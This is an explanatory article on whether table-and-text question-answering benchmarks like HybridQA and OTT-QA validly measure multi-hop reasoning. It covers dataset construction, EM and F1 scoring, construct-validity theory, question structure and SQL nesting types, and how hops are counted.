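# Whether multi-hop table-and-text question benchmarks measure reasoning, and how their validity is tested

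## Questions over tables and text, and how answers are scored

In table-and-text question answering, a computer system answers questions using one or more tables and written passages. Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, fixed collections of questions with a recorded answer for each. *HybridQA* (Chen, Zha and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first large benchmark of this kind, with questions meant to require both the table and the text. Several others followed. Critics now doubt that a high score on these benchmarks shows the reasoning their creators meant to test.

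One of HybridQA's tables lists the people who carried Myanmar's flag at the Olympic Games. Each row gives an edition of the Games, its year, and the flag bearer's name and gender. The year links to a passage about those Games, and the name links to a short biography. Lam and Liu's Stanford lecture slides, *SUQL*, reproduce a question about this table: "When was the flag bearer of Rio Olympic born?"

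The table has no column for the host city, so a reader starts with the passages linked from the year column and finds that Rio de Janeiro hosted the 2016 Games. The flag bearer in the 2016 row is Yan Naing Soe, and his linked biography gives the answer, his date of birth, as 31 January 1979.

A hop is one step of looking up or deriving a fact that a later step uses. In the Rio question, the year 2016 leads to a name, and the name leads to a date. Datasets count hops differently. *Open Question Answering over Tables and Text* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the benchmark OTT-QA, counts the tables and passages a reader must open, so the Rio question has three hops. *SPARTA* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) generates questions from database queries and counts the links between each query and the one nested inside it. By that count the Rio question has two hops, because its three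 nested queries (which Games, which athlete, which date) have two links.

A table-text question is cross-modal if answering it requires both the tables and the text. The flag-bearer table holds no birth dates, so the Rio question needs text. It may not need the table, though. If Yan Naing Soe's biography also mentions that he carried the flag in 2016, as it now does, a reader can answer the question from the text alone.

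A question's difficulty also depends on what the system is given. In the oracle setting, the system receives the right tables and passages, while in the retrieval setting it must find them in a large collection. HybridQA uses the oracle setting, although even there a table comes with 44 links on average and the system has to pick the useful ones. Having to search greatly reduced the accuracy of HYBRIDER, a system designed for HybridQA, when Chen and colleagues tested it on OTT-QA. It matched the recorded answer on 43.0% of test questions when given the correct table and its links, but on 9.7% when it had to work from search engine results.

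### Building HybridQA and OTT-QA

For HybridQA, Chen and colleagues collected about 13,000 Wikipedia tables of 5 to 20 rows and 3 to 6 columns, small enough for a crowd worker to view comfortably. For each hyperlink in a table, they stored at most the first twelve sentences of the linked page's introduction. They then posted one task per table on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Each task paid a worker $2.30 to read the table and its passages and write six questions with answers. Tasks took twelve minutes on average, or two minutes per question, including reading time.

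The instructions required questions that needed several steps across both table and text. The answer had to be the shortest piece of text from a cell or a passage that was enough to answer the question. Five computer science graduate students decided which tasks to accept.

Workers favored the top of the table and the first few sentences of a passage, which would have made the benchmark easier to game. The team therefore highlighted other regions of the table for them to ask about and rejected tasks whose answers were all near the start of the passages. "Fake" hybrid questions, as the authors call them, were harder to deal with. Their example asks when the Burmese runner who carried the flag at the 2012 Olympics was born. The question seems to need the 2012 row, but the table contains only one runner, Zaw Win Thet, so his biography is enough. The graduate students had to spot such questions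 by eye and reject them.

The tasks produced about 78,000 questions. Automatic filters then removed a question if its answer appeared in neither the table nor the passages, if the answer was longer than 20 words, or if a simple word-matching search found the answer passage without using the table. That left 69,611 questions, split into 62,682 for training, 3,466 for development and 3,463 for testing. To make the development and test sets harder, the authors classed 35% of questions as hard, using surface features such as table size and the similarity between question and answer passage, and drew half of the development and test questions from that group.

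Most HybridQA questions make sense only beside their table. The Rio question, for example, never mentions Myanmar, though every delegation there had a flag bearer. OTT-QA, which an overlapping team built later in 2020, needed questions that could stand alone, so Chen and colleagues paid crowd workers to rewrite the HybridQA questions. They first dropped tables with too little descriptive information and questions longer than 30 words, which left about 46,000 questions. In the first pass, workers could only insert words, using as few as possible to make the answer unique and drawing on the page title, section title and section text. This often produced clumsy sentences, so the team sent the worst quarter back for more natural wording.

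The rewritten questions all concerned tables from HybridQA, while far more tables in the new collection had no questions about them, and a system might learn to exploit that pattern. The team therefore sampled 1,100 of the new tables and gathered 2,200 questions about them, mainly for the development and test sets. The benchmark has 41,469 training questions, 2,214 development questions and 2,158 test questions. To answer them, a system must search more than 400,000 tables and 5 million passages, and it gets hyperlinks from cells to passages only in the training data.

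### Financial benchmarks

Three datasets draw on company reports and centre on arithmetic. For *TAT-QA*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2021) had annotators with financial training write 16,552 questions over 182 reports. One asks what share of Microsoft's 2019 revenue came from its commercial cloud business. The text gives the cloud revenue as $38.1 billion and the table gives total revenue as $125,843 million, so the answer is 30.28%. For *FinQA* (2021), financial experts wrote 8,281 questions and recorded the calculation behind each answer. For *MultiHiertt*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2022) assembled 10,440 questions, 2,119 of them from FinQA, over documents that average almost four tables each. In one example, the reader uses one table to find which business segment had the most funds in 2017, then adds up that segment's changes in product and service sales from another: (11,087 − 10,064) +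 (2,009 − 2,067) = 965. Many questions in these datasets use only tables or only text. By the annotators' labels, about 49% of MultiHiertt's questions and 32% of TAT-QA's draw on both, and *Numerical Reasoning for Financial Reports* (2023) puts FinQA's share at 14%.

### Exact match and F1

Two scores are standard on these benchmarks. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to the recorded one, usually after the scoring program has removed differences in capitals and punctuation. F1 gives credit for partial overlap. It combines precision P, the share of the system's words that appear in the recorded answer, with recall R, the share of the recorded words that the system produced:

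F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Lam and Liu give an example from HybridQA in which the recorded answer was "Johnson City" and their system answered "Johnson City, Tenessee" [sic]. The system named the right place, but the extra word makes the strings differ, so EM is 0. Two of the system's three words are in the recorded answer, so P = 2/3, and both recorded words are in the system's answer, so R = 1. F1 is then (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8. Lam and Liu examined 72 of their system's errors and attributed 37.5% to format mismatches like this one.

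F1 can also give a wrong answer too much credit. Suppose a system answers the Rio question with "31 January 1978". The date is off by a year, but two of its three words match, so P, R and F1 are all 2/3.

For answers that are lists, the same formula applies to the items. One SPARTA question asks which Western Conference teams faced the Celtics more than once in the NBA Finals, and the recorded answer is "Rockets, Lakers". A system that returns only "Lakers" scores 0 on EM. Its one item is correct (P = 1), but it found only one of the two teams (R = 1/2), so F1 = (2 × 1 × 1/2) / (1 + 1/2) = 0.67. This incomplete answer gets the same F1 as the wrong birthday.

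Partial credit makes little sense for numbers, so Zhu and colleagues changed the metric. In TAT-QA, a numerical answer gets an F1 of 0 unless the number and its scale together equal the recorded value exactly. Their example of a scale error is a share price of 0.22 that a system reported as 0.22 million. They also count a missing minus sign as an error, whereas the earlier version of the metric ignored it.

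A benchmark's headline score is the average of its scores on all questions, usually out of 100. Every exact match also has an F1 of 1, so the F1 average is never lower than the EM average. The difference is credit for answers that only partly match.

### Scores since 2020

HYBRIDER, the first system to combine both kinds of evidence on HybridQA, scored 43.8 EM and 50.6 F1 on the test set. Chen and colleagues reported that systems restricted to the table or to the passages stayed below 20 EM. For a human baseline, they gave crowd workers 500 test questions with their tables and scored the responses against the recorded answers, which yielded 88.2 EM and 93.5 F1. These were ordinary crowd workers, so a careful person might score higher. The scores also fall whenever a worker phrases a correct answer differently from the recorded one.

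Trained systems closed about half of that gap within three years. *S3HQA* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports 62.8 EM for POINTR, a 2021 system, and 67.9 EM and 75.5 F1 for its own system. It also reports a test of GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, which was prompted with two worked examples and the evidence that the S3HQA system had selected. With no further training on the task, GPT-3.5 scored 60.3 EM and 72.1 F1 on the development set.

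Park and colleagues tested two newer systems that rely on prompting. ODYSSEY turns the table and its linked documents into a graph for the language model to explore, and HProPro has the model write a program and then runs it. With GPT-5 as the underlying model, ODYSSEY scored 55.3 EM and 69.5 F1 on HybridQA, and HProPro scored 59.7 EM and 70.5 F1. Much of this performance comes from the underlying model, because the same two systems had F1 scores of 42.2 and 25.3 with the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

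Systems built on GPT-5 score below a much smaller trained system from 2023, probably partly because of how their answers are worded. A system trained on more than 60,000 HybridQA answers learns how those answers are usually phrased. Without that training, a prompted model is less likely to match the phrasing. HProPro's two scores are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. About 40% of its answers failed to match exactly, but those answers still had an average F1 of about 0.27. This partial credit could come from correct answers in the wrong form or from wrong answers that happened to share some words with the expected ones.

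Scores on OTT-QA have also risen. The best system in the original paper scored 27.2 EM on the test set. Park and colleagues report 58.6 EM and 65.2 F1 for HELIOS, a recent search system, with a reader trained on the benchmark, and 47.7 EM and 56.0 F1 when the reader is HProPro with GPT-5.

These scores measure how often a system's answer matches a recorded string, but people also read them as evidence about reasoning. Lei and colleagues conclude from their HybridQA results that their system "can effectively handle multi-hop reasoning". Park and colleagues take low scores on their own benchmark as evidence of "fundamental weaknesses in current cross-modal reasoning".

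## What a high score has to show before it counts as reasoning

Lei and colleagues and Park and colleagues both infer an ability, which nobody can observe directly, from a score. Psychologists faced the same problem decades earlier with tests of intelligence and personality. Such a test needs what they call construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability its users say it measures.

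Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a construct as an attribute that people are assumed to have and that shows in their test performance. They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for an examiner who only wants to predict sweating, but one who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. The scores also correlate 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and hardly at all with vocational aims or social class, a pattern that fits anxiety but not ambition.

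Cronbach and Meehl treat validity as a matter of degree. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is by definition independent of knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in scores comes from something other than creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires creativity, 0.60² = 36% is a tentative lower bound on creativity's share. That share then lies between 36% and 84%.

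Forty years later, Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of the meaning people give a score, not of the test itself. A HybridQA score can therefore be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Messick named two threats to validity and expected to find both in every test.

One threat to validity is construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out important parts of the ability. A table-text benchmark without counting questions has this fault if its users consider counting part of reasoning. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where something besides the ability affects the scores. It can raise them, as when a table lists only one runner and his biography reveals the answer, or lower them, as when "Johnson City, Tenessee" fails to match "Johnson City".

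Whether an influence on a score is irrelevant depends on the claim the score is used to support. HYBRIDER lost most of its accuracy when it had to search for its evidence. The difficulty of that search is irrelevant to a claim about reasoning over given evidence, but it matters for a claim about answering questions from Wikipedia, because that task includes finding the evidence.

### Reliability, difficulty and ranking

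Reliability is one of three qualities of a benchmark that are easy to mistake for validity. A reliable test gives consistent scores when repeated. A system that answers flag-bearer questions from the biographies alone, without reading the table, might score 70 on each half of the questions and 70 again next month. Its score would be reliable but would give no evidence that the system can combine a table with text.

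A question's difficulty doesn't show that it tests reasoning either. If HybridQA recorded the wrong birthday for Yan Naing Soe, the Rio question would be among the hardest in the benchmark, because every system that reasoned correctly would be marked wrong.

A benchmark can also rank systems correctly without measuring the ability it is meant to test. In Park and colleagues' tests, HProPro scored far higher on HybridQA with GPT-5 than with GPT-3.5-turbo. That order is correct, since GPT-5 is the stronger model, but it would probably be the same if every question needed only a careful reading of one passage.

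### The argument from score to ability

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the step from score to conclusion as a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a set of assumptions, and I is the inference someone wants to draw. They ask researchers to state the inference, list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against each one, and then cut the inference back to what the evidence supports. For table-text benchmarks, the argument goes like this:

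1. The recorded answers are right.
2. A system cannot reach a right answer without the intended steps.
3. The questions cover the range of reasoning claimed.
4. Success carries over to new questions of that kind.

Therefore, a high score shows the ability.

If rechecking the recorded answers against the tables and passages showed that many were wrong, that would refute premise 1. Wrong recorded answers usually lower a good system's score, but a system can also gain points by matching them. If 10 of 100 recorded answers are wrong, a system that reasons perfectly scores 90. A system that scores 95 must have matched at least five wrong answers, perhaps because it learned the annotators' habits from the training questions.

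Premise 2 fails for a question if a system can still answer it after the tester removes the table or the passages. This shows that a shortcut exists, but not that the system used it when it had all the evidence. People can also disagree about which steps a system must perform. A model that already knows Rio hosted the 2016 Games can skip the first hop of the Rio question. Skipping it matters for a claim about multi-hop reasoning, but much less for a claim about combining tables with text.

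Testing premise 3 requires sorting the questions by the kind of reasoning they need. The premise fails if an important kind is rare or missing, as critics say counting is. The sorting requires a list of the kinds that the benchmark should include. Cronbach and Meehl describe how to cover those kinds by defining the universe of possible questions and then sampling from it systematically. In HybridQA, by contrast, crowd workers largely decided what steps a question would need.

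Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should define the ability they want to measure before they write any questions. A nomological network, an idea from Cronbach and Meehl, is a map of how an ability relates to particular tasks and to other abilities. For human reasoning, Freiesleben takes the map from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of cognitive abilities. The theory classifies continuing a sequence, solving a syllogism and planning a search as reasoning tasks, and predicts that reasoning scores will rise with working memory. Without a comparable map for table-text reasoning, researchers who agree about every question in a benchmark can still disagree about whether the questions cover enough of the ability.

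Premise 4 fails if scores drop sharply on fresh questions of the same kind about new tables. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which a score predicts performance on such questions. The test questions must be independent of the model, drawn independently from the same population as the new ones, and numerous enough. HybridQA easily has enough questions. If its 3,463 test questions were independent, a score of 60 would have a 95% margin of error of about 1.6 points. Questions about the same table aren't fully independent, so the real margin is somewhat wider. Independence from the model is harder to ensure, because language models train on large parts of the web and HybridQA comes from Wikipedia.

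A claim that a high score shows reasoning also has to specify the kind of question it covers. Park and colleagues report that systems with over 70 F1 on HybridQA lose more than 30 points on SPARTA, whose questions include grouping and deeper chains of steps. This drop is evidence against the claim that HybridQA scores show table-text reasoning in general. It is not evidence against the narrower claim that they show a system can follow short lookups, because SPARTA's questions are of a different kind.

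A false premise makes a high score weaker evidence that a system can reason, but doesn't show that it can't. To conclude from low scores that models reason badly, one also has to make assumptions: that the questions are clear, the recorded answers are right, the scoring accepts correct answers that are worded differently, and nothing besides the reasoning makes the questions hard.

### When a benchmark overstates an ability

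If a system scores higher on a benchmark than it would on an ideal test of the same ability, the benchmark overstates that ability by the difference between the two scores. An ideal test has a correct answer key, no shortcuts, and each kind of question in the proportion that the claim about the system's ability implies.

This can happen even with perfect labels and no shortcuts. In the example below, which uses invented figures, the benchmark has 100 questions, most of them simple lookups.

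| Kind of question | Number in the benchmark | System A's success rate | System B's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short lookup, like the Rio question | 90 | 80% | 75% |
| Several branches meeting at one step | 10 | 50% | 65% |
| Counting or averaging over many rows | 0 | 20% | 55% |
| **Score on the benchmark** | 100 | **77** | **74** |
| **Score if all three kinds were equally common** | | **50** | **65** |

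System A gets 72 lookups and 5 branching questions right, for a score of 77. This is close to its true rate of 80 on short lookups, but 27 points higher than its true rate when all three kinds of question count equally.

Giving the three kinds of question equal weight is a choice. If the claim concerned a workplace where 80% of questions were lookups and the other two kinds made up 10% each, A's ideal score would be 71 and the overstatement only 6 points. Anyone who says that a benchmark overstates reasoning should therefore say which mix of questions they are assuming.

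Shortcuts would also inflate the narrow result for lookups. Suppose A answered 80% of all lookup questions correctly but only 60% of those that the text alone could not answer. The benchmark score of 77 would then overstate even A's ability to do short lookups by 17 points.

### How benchmark papers argue for validity

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often benchmark creators address these questions. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini, a small language model, reduced them to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers chose the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models, then answered 21 questions about each paper.

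Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but close to half of those definitions were contested. In 61.2% of the papers, the definition combined several abilities, which makes it easy to test some and neglect others. Exact matching was the most common scoring method, and 81.3% of the papers used it at least in part. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to.

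These figures describe only what authors wrote, and a paper can defend a poor benchmark at length or never discuss the validity of a sound one. The coding was also somewhat subjective. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review excludes benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, several of which apply directly to the four premises. They ask creators to ensure coverage by defining the ability, testing its parts separately and sampling questions that represent it. They also suggest testing other required skills separately to keep them from affecting the score. For example, if a benchmark needs world knowledge but isn't meant to measure it, creators should first check whether the model has that knowledge. They recommend checking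 for test questions in training data, keeping some questions secret, and studying errors to see whether they are failures of the intended ability. Finally, they advise creators to use statistical tests, justify the benchmark's validity openly, and report the limits of reused data. This last recommendation applies to OTT-QA, which took most of its questions from HybridQA and could inherit their faults.

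They apply the recommendations to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and judge it a generally valid measure of performance on such problems. They are less comfortable with treating its scores as evidence of "logical reasoning". As in the verdict on System A, the benchmark measures something narrow well, but the broader claim is questionable.

### Estimating abilities from many scores

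Another approach compares scores across many tests. Two tests of the same ability should rank systems similarly, which psychologists call convergent validity. They should also agree more with each other than with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) builds a statistical model on this idea, using the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 sets of puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. One set, "Penguins in a table", asks about the entries of a small table.

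Large language models tend to do better than small ones at almost everything, so a statistical method that looks for common abilities may simply find size. Kearns tries to prevent this by including size in the equations:

f = w log n + u

x = L f + e

Here n is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a language model, and f is the model's levels on five unnamed abilities. The weights w give the effect of size on each ability, and u is the part of each ability that size doesn't explain. The scores x depend on the abilities through a table of weights L, plus an error e specific to each test. Before fitting the equations, Kearns transforms the scores to allow for lucky guesses and for the S-shaped curve that scores tend to follow as size increases.

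An ordinary analysis, with neither size nor the transformation, found one dominant ability that accounted for 72% of the variation the tests had in common. Kearns interprets this ability as a stand-in for size. In the full model, which includes both size and the transformation, the three largest abilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns attributes this more even split to including size. But his version with the transformation and without size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the transformation seems to explain the split.

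Including size improved two standard measures that weigh fit against complexity, but measures of fit alone got slightly worse. Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a set of puzzles left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method that ignores test-specific errors. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single set of puzzles.

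Kearns interprets the three main abilities as simple listing and parsing, a feel for meaning, and keeping track of several steps. He chose these labels by looking at which puzzles grouped together, so they are hypotheses for a later study to test. He also doubts that theories of human ability will fit language models, whereas Freiesleben would start from one and revise it. Kearns cites Ilić and Gignac, who tried to sort leaderboard tests by the Cattell–Horn–Carroll abilities and found that the grouping did not fit the data acceptably. That result counts against using the human theory unchanged, which Freiesleben doesn't propose.

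### Is a correct ranking enough?

Some researchers would say that all this asks too much of a benchmark, which only has to show which system is better. Moritz Hardt makes this case in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that introduces his 2025 book of the same name. In image recognition, models' accuracy changed even between similar datasets, but their ranking mostly stayed the same. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images, to be as unlike the standard ImageNet as possible. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

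A ranking may be enough for someone choosing between two systems to answer more questions like HybridQA's. It doesn't show that a system is good at multi-hop reasoning, because the best of several systems may still be bad at it. The ranking can also change when the mix of questions changes. In the invented table, A beats B by 3 points on the benchmark but loses by 15 when all three kinds of question are equally common.

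Hardt himself doubts that model rankings are as stable for language models as they were for image-recognition models. Developers train language models on different and often undisclosed data, so a weaker model may score higher because it was trained on more material like the test. He proposes training every model on the same task-specific examples before comparing them.

Even a stable ranking of models doesn't show which ability the benchmarks measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks often agreed as closely with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. This supports Hardt's view that rankings carry over from one benchmark to another, but it also means that a high place on a reasoning benchmark is weak evidence of reasoning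 in particular. A general ability that helps with every test could produce the same pattern, and Desai and colleagues did not control for such an ability.

Desai and colleagues also found that the form of a test affects how models rank. Across benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Their rankings agreed well with those from HELM, an earlier evaluation project, on ten benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.74. On four others the average was only 0.25, probably because HELM had shown the models worked examples and they had not. Those four benchmarks had models write free answers and scored them by exact match, as HybridQA and OTT-QA do. The comparison covered only three models, so it is weak evidence that rankings on table-text benchmarks are equally unstable.

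## How deep and how branched the questions are

Premise 3 in the argument from score to ability was that a benchmark's questions cover the claimed range of reasoning. Researchers can describe a question by its shape (how its steps depend on one another) and by the operations it requires, such as counting. Park and colleagues find the older benchmarks narrow in both respects. They write that the questions "seldom demand more than two hops", have steps that form a single chain, and rarely involve aggregation or grouping.

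### Chains, stars and trees

Three basketball questions, adapted from ones in SPARTA, illustrate the shapes. "Which centers earn more than the highest-paid Phoenix Suns player?" is a chain because each step needs the result of the one before. A reader finds the top salary at the Suns, then the players who earn more, then the centers among them.

The question "Which centers have won the defensive player of the year award and earned over $2 million in 2004–05?" has a star structure with two branches. A reader can list the award winners and the high earners in either order, because neither list depends on the other. The branches meet when the reader looks for centers who are on both lists.

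In a tree-shaped question, a branch can have steps of its own. An example is "Which centers have won the defensive player of the year award and earn more than the highest-paid Suns player?" One branch is a list of award winners, but the other starts with a search for the Suns' top salary.

Depth is the number of levels of nested steps below the final step, and breadth is the number of branches that meet at one step. The chain has depth 2 and breadth 1, the star has depth 1 and breadth 2, and the tree has depth 2 and breadth 2. The Rio question is a chain of depth 2.

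### Counting, grouping and other operations

Database users write questions like these in SQL, the standard language for querying tables. SELECT names the column to return, FROM names the table, and WHERE gives the conditions a row must meet. "Who won the MVP award in 1986?" becomes `SELECT player FROM awards WHERE season = 1986 AND award = 'MVP'`, and the answer is Larry Bird. This query is a plain lookup, which finds a row and copies a cell. The next table lists operations that go beyond lookup.

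| Operation | Question | SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | How many films have an average rating above 5.5? | `SELECT COUNT(title) FROM ratings WHERE avg_rating > 5.5` |
| Grouping | How many times has each team lost the NBA Finals to the Celtics? | `SELECT loser, COUNT(*) FROM finals WHERE winner = 'Celtics' GROUP BY loser` |
| Filtering on groups | Which teams have lost the Finals to the Celtics more than once? | `SELECT loser FROM finals WHERE winner = 'Celtics' GROUP BY loser HAVING COUNT(*) > 1` |
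| Ordering | Who are the five tallest players? | `SELECT player FROM players ORDER BY height DESC LIMIT 5` |
| Negation | Which films do not feature Matt Smith? | `SELECT title FROM films WHERE title NOT IN (SELECT title FROM roles WHERE actor = 'Matt Smith')` |

Aggregation computes one value, such as a count or an average, from many rows. That value often appears nowhere in the evidence, and a reader who misses a single row can get it wrong. SPARTA's version of the film question also sets a minimum for the median rating, and its answer is 4,877.

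Grouping sorts the rows into groups and computes a value for each group. HAVING then filters the groups, much as WHERE filters rows. The table's example is a reworded version of the SPARTA question about the Celtics. The original question is about which teams "faced" the Celtics more than once, but its query counts only the Finals that the Celtics won.

Ordering sorts the rows, and LIMIT keeps the first few. Negation selects things absent from a list, so a reader has to check the whole list before including a film.

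### Queries inside queries

The negation example contains a second query in parentheses. Won Kim's *On Optimizing an SQL-like Nested Query* (1982) classified such nested queries, and *Optimization of Nested SQL Queries Revisited* (Ganski and Wong, 1987) summarizes four of his types. They differ in whether the inner query aggregates and whether it depends on the row that the outer query is examining.

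- Type N does neither. "Which centers have won the MVP award?" needs a list of winners and a check of who is on it: `SELECT player FROM players WHERE position = 'Center' AND player IN (SELECT player FROM awards WHERE award = 'MVP')`.
- Type A aggregates. "Which players earn more than the league average?" needs one number, which the reader compares with every salary: `SELECT player FROM salaries WHERE salary > (SELECT AVG(salary) FROM salaries)`.
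- Type J depends on the outer row. "Which players have played for a team in the city where they were born?" needs a different check for each player: `SELECT player FROM players p WHERE player IN (SELECT player FROM rosters r WHERE r.city = p.birthplace)`.
- Type JA does both. "Which players earn more than their own team's average?" compares each salary with an average that depends on the player's team: `SELECT player FROM salaries s WHERE salary > (SELECT AVG(salary) FROM salaries t WHERE t.team = s.team)`.

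Kim was concerned with speed. A database can run a type N or A inner query once and reuse the result, but the standard method of the time ran a type J or JA inner query again for every relevant outer row. Similarly, a person needs one calculation to find the league average but thirty to find the team averages.

Even experts can get type JA queries wrong. Ganski and Wong discuss a query for the parts that have as many units in stock as there were shipments of them before 1980. The warehouse holds six units of part 3 and received two shipments of it before 1980. It holds one unit of part 10 and received one shipment, and it holds no units of part 8 and received no shipments, so the answer is parts 10 and 8. Kim's method for speeding up such queries first groups the early shipments by part. Part 8 has no early shipments, so it gets no group and is left out of the answer. Werner Kiessling discovered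 this error in 1984. A reader who considers only the parts on the shipment list would make the same mistake.

The Rio question uses only type N, twice. By contrast, 64.3% of SPARTA's nested queries include type A, 57.8% type N, 32.4% type J and 15.2% type JA. The percentages total more than 100% because one query can contain several types.

### The mix of questions in HybridQA and OTT-QA

Chen and colleagues sorted HybridQA's questions into six types by the route from question to answer. In the table below, the first three examples are real HybridQA questions and the other three are invented.

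| Type | Route to the answer | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Table, then passage | Who were the builders of the mosque in Herat with fire temples? | 23.4% |
| II | Passage, then table | What is the state flower of the smallest state by area? | 20.3% |
| III | Passage, then table, then another passage | When was the flag bearer of Rio Olympic born? | 35.1% |
| IV | A table condition and a passage condition together pick out a cell | Which judoka carried the flag in 2016? | 17.3% |
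| V | Two parallel chains, then a comparison | Who is older, the 2012 or the 2016 flag bearer? | 3.1% |
| VI | Several parallel chains, then a superlative | Who is the youngest flag bearer? | 0.8% |

Types I to III are chains and make up 78.8% of the questions. Types V and VI have parallel branches, so Park and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they describe the reasoning as "confined to short, linear chains". These two types together make up 3.9% of the questions, so if the test set has the same mix, a system that fails all of them loses only 3.9 points.

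Type IV questions are harder to classify. The judoka question has one condition from the table and one from the biographies, which together identify a single name, so it can be seen as a small star. In SQL, however, the year is a condition in the outer query and only the biography needs a nested query, so the question has a single branch by Park and colleagues' method. Counting type IV as a star would raise HybridQA's share of branching questions from 3.9% to 21.2%.

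Aggregation is even rarer. Chen and colleagues compared each recorded answer with the cells and passages and classed 828 of the 69,611 answers (1.2%) as computed, for example by counting, adding or averaging. Their paper gives the share as 1.1%, and Park and colleagues cite that figure as the share of questions that involve aggregation. The share is higher in the sets that researchers use to report scores, at 2.7% of development questions (92 of 3,466) and 2.1% of test questions (72 of 3,463).

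These figures leave out some questions that require processing many rows. The instructions to crowd workers allowed superlatives such as "the earliest Olympic event". Finding the earliest event requires comparing all the years (in SQL, using MIN or ordering the rows), but the answer still appears in a cell or a passage, so the question doesn't count as computed. Chen and colleagues also warn that their matching was approximate. If the answer to a counting question is 3 and the table contains an unrelated 3, the matching could misclassify the question.

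The lack of counting questions follows largely from the rule that every answer had to appear in a cell or passage. The filter that enforced this rule should have removed most computed answers, and it is unclear how 828 of them passed. HYBRIDER also copies every answer from a cell or passage, so it cannot count or add. This could lower its test-set score by at most about 2 points.

Chen and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen OTT-QA questions and found that 13% needed one table or one passage, 57% needed one of each, and 30% needed two passages and a table. With a sample this small, the 30% figure has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. Some of the questions could also be answered in more than one way, because Wikipedia often repeats a fact in several places.

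Their search experiments also suggest that few OTT-QA questions need a long series of dependent searches. A second round of search, guided by the results of the first, greatly increased the chance of finding the evidence, but a third round made very little difference. This is weaker evidence than the hand count, because a search system can find two of three documents in its first round if the question contains clues to both.

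*Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2025), which compares 15 datasets of questions about tables, lists aggregation and comparison among OTT-QA's query types. The list shows which types occur but not how often, so it doesn't contradict the critics. Chen and colleagues themselves report that relatively few OTT-QA questions require what they call numerical reasoning, such as finding the row with the highest or earliest value.

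The complaint about aggregation applies much less to the financial benchmarks, where arithmetic is the main task. For example, the MultiHiertt question about changes in product and service sales requires adding two differences. But according to Park and colleagues, none of the three financial datasets supports grouping or filtering on groups.

### What counts as a hop

Chen and colleagues say that most HybridQA questions need two or three hops. Park and colleagues say that such questions rarely need more than two, but the groups count different things, so both can be right.

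One question from Chen and colleagues' HybridQA asks for the capacity of a venue named after Juan Antonio Samaranch, a former president of the International Olympic Committee. The table gives the venues and their capacities, and a linked passage explains the name. Here are three ways to count the steps:

- Moves between pieces of evidence, as in HybridQA's description of type II: the reader finds the passage, goes to the venue's cell that links to it, and moves along the row to the capacity. That is three steps.
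- Tables and passages that the reader opens, as in OTT-QA: one passage and one table, or two hops.
- Links between nested queries, as in SPARTA: an inner query finds the venue and an outer query returns its capacity, which makes one hop.

Part of the difference arises because Chen and colleagues count a move from one cell to its neighbor in the same row as a reasoning step, whereas in SQL that move only means naming a different column after SELECT.

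The SPARTA count can even fall to zero without any change to the question. Kim showed that a database can rewrite a type N or type J query as a single query that joins the two tables, matching their rows on a shared column. The Samaranch question then becomes "join the venues to their passages, keep the row whose passage mentions Samaranch, and return the capacity", which has no nested query. So the number of links depends on how someone writes the query as well as on the question. Park and colleagues keep their counts consistent by having the language model that writes SPARTA's queries use nested queries instead of joins. HybridQA and OTT-QA questions come without SQL, so a critic who counts their hops this way has to decide how to write each query.

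Changing the unit can also change which of two questions looks deeper. One SPARTA question asks for the point guards drafted from 2000 to 2005 who had more than four three-pointers, eight field goals and one steal in a single game. Its SQL has one nested query, so it counts as one hop, compared with two for the Rio question. But the facts about individual games come from written reports, and SPARTA's database covers 6,665 games. A reader without a database would have to check every reported game that one of these players took part in, whereas the Rio question requires only one table and two passages. The point guard question is therefore much deeper by OTT-QA's count.

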